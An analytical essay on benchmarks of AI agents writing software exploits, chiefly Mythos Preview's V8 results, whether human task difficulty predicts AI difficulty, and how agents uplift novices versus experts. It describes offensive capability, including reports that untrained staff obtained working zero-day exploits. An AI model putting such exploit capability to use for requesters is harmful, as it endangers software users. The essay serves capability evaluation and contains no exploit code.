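Lee read Mythos Preview's ExploitBench transcripts to check that its successes were legitimate and to look for cheating. He wrote, in comments reposted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), that the work was what he would expect from a "fairly competent" researcher in browser or JavaScript engine security. He mentioned how Mythos Preview reasoned about the bug, tested hypotheses, fixed its own mistakes and wrote helper programs.

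One of the two cases that stood out was a V8 bug from 2024. Attackers had used it before it was fixed, but nobody had published a report or a working demonstration. Mythos Preview reproduced the bug, which Lee says researchers had tried to do for more than a year without success.

The other was the unusually reliable exploit that Mythos Preview built for a 2023 bug. Lee had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote the original v8CTF exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique and wrote that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

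This doesn't necessarily mean that Lee and his colleague couldn't have done it. They already had an exploit that worked some of the time, and a person who expects a plan to take weeks has good reason to choose a simpler one. When people call a plan too difficult, they are partly judging whether it is worth the effort, and that judgement changes when an operator can have an agent try it for only $200.

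Lee is very well placed to judge, but he is one reader, he knew which model had produced the transcripts, and he had helped design the test. A stronger comparison would mix the transcripts with human researchers' notes on the same bugs and ask several experts to rank them without knowing the source of each. His verdict also describes how the model works more than how often it succeeds. The model failed to run its own code on 23 of the 41 bugs in the main test, and nobody knows how many a fairly competent researcher would have exploited.

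### Are tasks that are hard for people also hard for AI?

AI testers often assume so. AISI's tiers, METR's time horizons and Cybench's ordering by first-solve time all rely on it.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Cybench in 2024, where no model working without help solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. AISI's results are also consistent with it, since models solved its easier tasks long before they completed their first expert task in 2025. ExploitBench's tiers follow the order in which a human exploit developer usually works, and none of the nine models reached a higher tier on more bugs than a lower one.

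ExploitBench's ordering is partly built in, however. An agent generally needs some control over memory inside V8's sandbox before it can get out, so the same pattern would appear for almost anyone. Where the order could vary, it did. On one bug that Lee and Brumley describe in detail, Mythos Preview demonstrated control inside the sandbox before it produced the crash that a person would usually start with. (The instructions told agents that they could pursue the higher capabilities first.)

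Cybench's result depends on the wide range of its tasks, the longest of which took people about 750 times as long as the shortest. Over that range, even a poor measure of difficulty will rank most of the easy tasks below most of the hard ones. But such a measure may not show whether a bug that takes an expert two weeks is harder for an agent than one that takes three weeks. Even among the tasks within the 11-minute limit, 27 per cent were solved by none of the eight models.

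The relationship between task length and success seems to have weakened for the strongest models. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks but solved the six longest tasks every time. If the same version of the model produced both results, its failures were all on shorter tasks.

Tests on real software contain more exceptions. In ExploitGym, the leading models did about as well on V8 as on ordinary programs, and Mythos Preview exploited a Windows bug that Microsoft had rated "unlikely" to be exploited. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview got far more out of a bug than experienced exploit researchers had expected.

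There is a simple way to check whether human difficulty still orders the tasks. Take every pair of tasks on which both the human times and the model's success rates differ, and calculate

$$C=\frac{\text{pairs in which the slower task for people has the lower success rate}}{\text{all such pairs}}$$

If $C$ is 1, the model always succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. If it is 0.5, human times predict which tasks are harder for the model no better than chance. Suppose four tasks take people 1, 4, 10 and 40 hours, and a model succeeds in 90, 60, 70 and 20 per cent of its attempts, respectively. In five of the six pairs of tasks, the model succeeds less often on the one that takes people longer, so $C$ is 0.83. Testers could recalculate $C$ for each new model and stop using human tiers when it falls too low.

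ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows patches don't include data on how long the exploits take people to write, so agents' results can't yet be compared with human working time. Bounty amounts can't substitute for those times in ExploitBench, because v8CTF offered the same $10,000 for each bug, however hard it was to exploit.

Human skill tiers are therefore still reasonable for sorting tasks roughly by difficulty, especially for weaker models. A tester with no other information should expect an agent to find a beginner's exercise easier than a browser exploit. But an agent may exploit a bug that experts have failed to exploit, or fail at an apprentice's task even though it can do expert ones.

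### What an agent adds to a novice or an expert

"AI helps novices build exploits" can mean that a novice has become more capable, or that the agent does the work and anyone could have typed the request. The hypothetical success rates below illustrate how to distinguish the two meanings.

| Who works on the bugs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A novice alone | 5% |
| An expert alone | 40% |
| The agent alone | 50% |
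| The novice with the agent | 50% |
| The expert with the agent | 70% |

The agent raises the novice's success rate by 45 percentage points, to 50 per cent, and the expert's by 30 points, so it seems to help novices more. But the novice adds nothing to what the agent does alone, while the expert adds 20 points. The novice's 50 per cent is useful for judging the risk of attacks by unskilled people, and the expert's additional 20 points can help an employer decide whether experts are still worth hiring.

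No published study seems to cover all five rows for the same set of bugs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user directs it to, and that staff with no security training have obtained working exploits from it. Both reports are consistent with a model that needs very little from its user. Unlike most novices, however, those staff had access to the company's most capable model and probably to colleagues who knew how to set it up.

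The most useful evidence on novices comes from RAND, which found that they can now use AI agents to solve contest challenges they had found very difficult with chatbots. Agents do most of the work themselves, whereas chatbots left much of it to the user, so the improvement reflects the agents' abilities more than the novices' own.

Schachner and Wachter followed one novice for almost a year, starting in late 2024. The student had six years' experience running computer systems but had taken only one university course in security. The student used an open-source agent framework to practise on five challenges from one contest, and then to try five from the national contest that the 29 survey respondents had attempted. Schachner and Wachter conclude that the agent made it easier to get started, by giving an overview and a structure to work within, and let the student try many strategies quickly.

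That is plausible, but the student was also one of the two researchers, and nobody knows how well the student would have done after a year of practice without AI. Schachner and Wachter ran no statistical tests because they had only one case. The survey respondents also reported their solving times from memory.

Evidence on experts comes mostly from contests. In the NeuroGrid contest, AI-assisted teams had a much higher solving rate than other teams overall, but only 1.69 times the others' rate among the top 5 per cent. AI may help strong teams less, or the contest may have had too few challenges to show a larger lead. There were only 36, so if the best human teams solved 21 each, no team could have solved more than about 1.7 times as many. Stronger teams may also have adopted AI sooner, which would make it look more useful than it was.

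A contest described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) came closer to the comparison in the table. Teams entered under defined levels of autonomy, from people working with an AI assistant to agents working alone, and submitted records of how they solved each challenge. Such records can show whether a person or the AI had the decisive idea. A fair comparison would also need to assign people to the levels at random, so that the best players didn't all end up in the same group.

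### Training newcomers who have agents

By the summer of 2026, agents could solve many of the exercises that beginners learn from. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that beginners who get the flag from a model before understanding the weakness gain almost no skill and may wrongly feel competent. It also argues that, in the longer term, fields such as cryptography and exploitation will slow down if contests stop producing the people with deep intuition who advance them. This second claim is harder to test than the first because AI systems may supply some of the advances themselves.

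Teachers had a version of this problem before AI agents. pwn.college keeps recordings of old help sessions, some of which give away a challenge's solution. Nelson and colleagues found that motivated learners used the recordings to study how others had reasoned, while students in the required course were more likely to skip to the answer. The instructors removed or shortened some recordings that were "too helpful", but they can't do the same with a commercial AI model's answers.

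Their experience suggests that the effect of AI will depend on why someone is learning. Volunteers who want to understand memory errors could ask a model to explain a page they can't follow, which is where Mattei and colleagues' beginners got stuck. Some of those beginners used ChatGPT, with mixed results. Students who only need to pass have a strong incentive to ask for the flag. Schachner and Wachter cite a study of people learning an unfamiliar software library in which those who used AI learned less and weren't significantly faster.

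Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that exploit development would soon require far less specialist expertise. If they are right, fewer people will need the full training, but someone will still have to check what the agents produce. Of the 29 people in the Austrian survey, only 10 per cent used autonomous agents, and 31 per cent had never used AI in their work. Many of today's contest players therefore learned without such help.

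According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, the most important comparison is between newcomers who learn with AI from the start and those who learned without it. Researchers would have to test both groups without AI at the end, because with an agent, both could capture the same flags whether or not they had learned anything.
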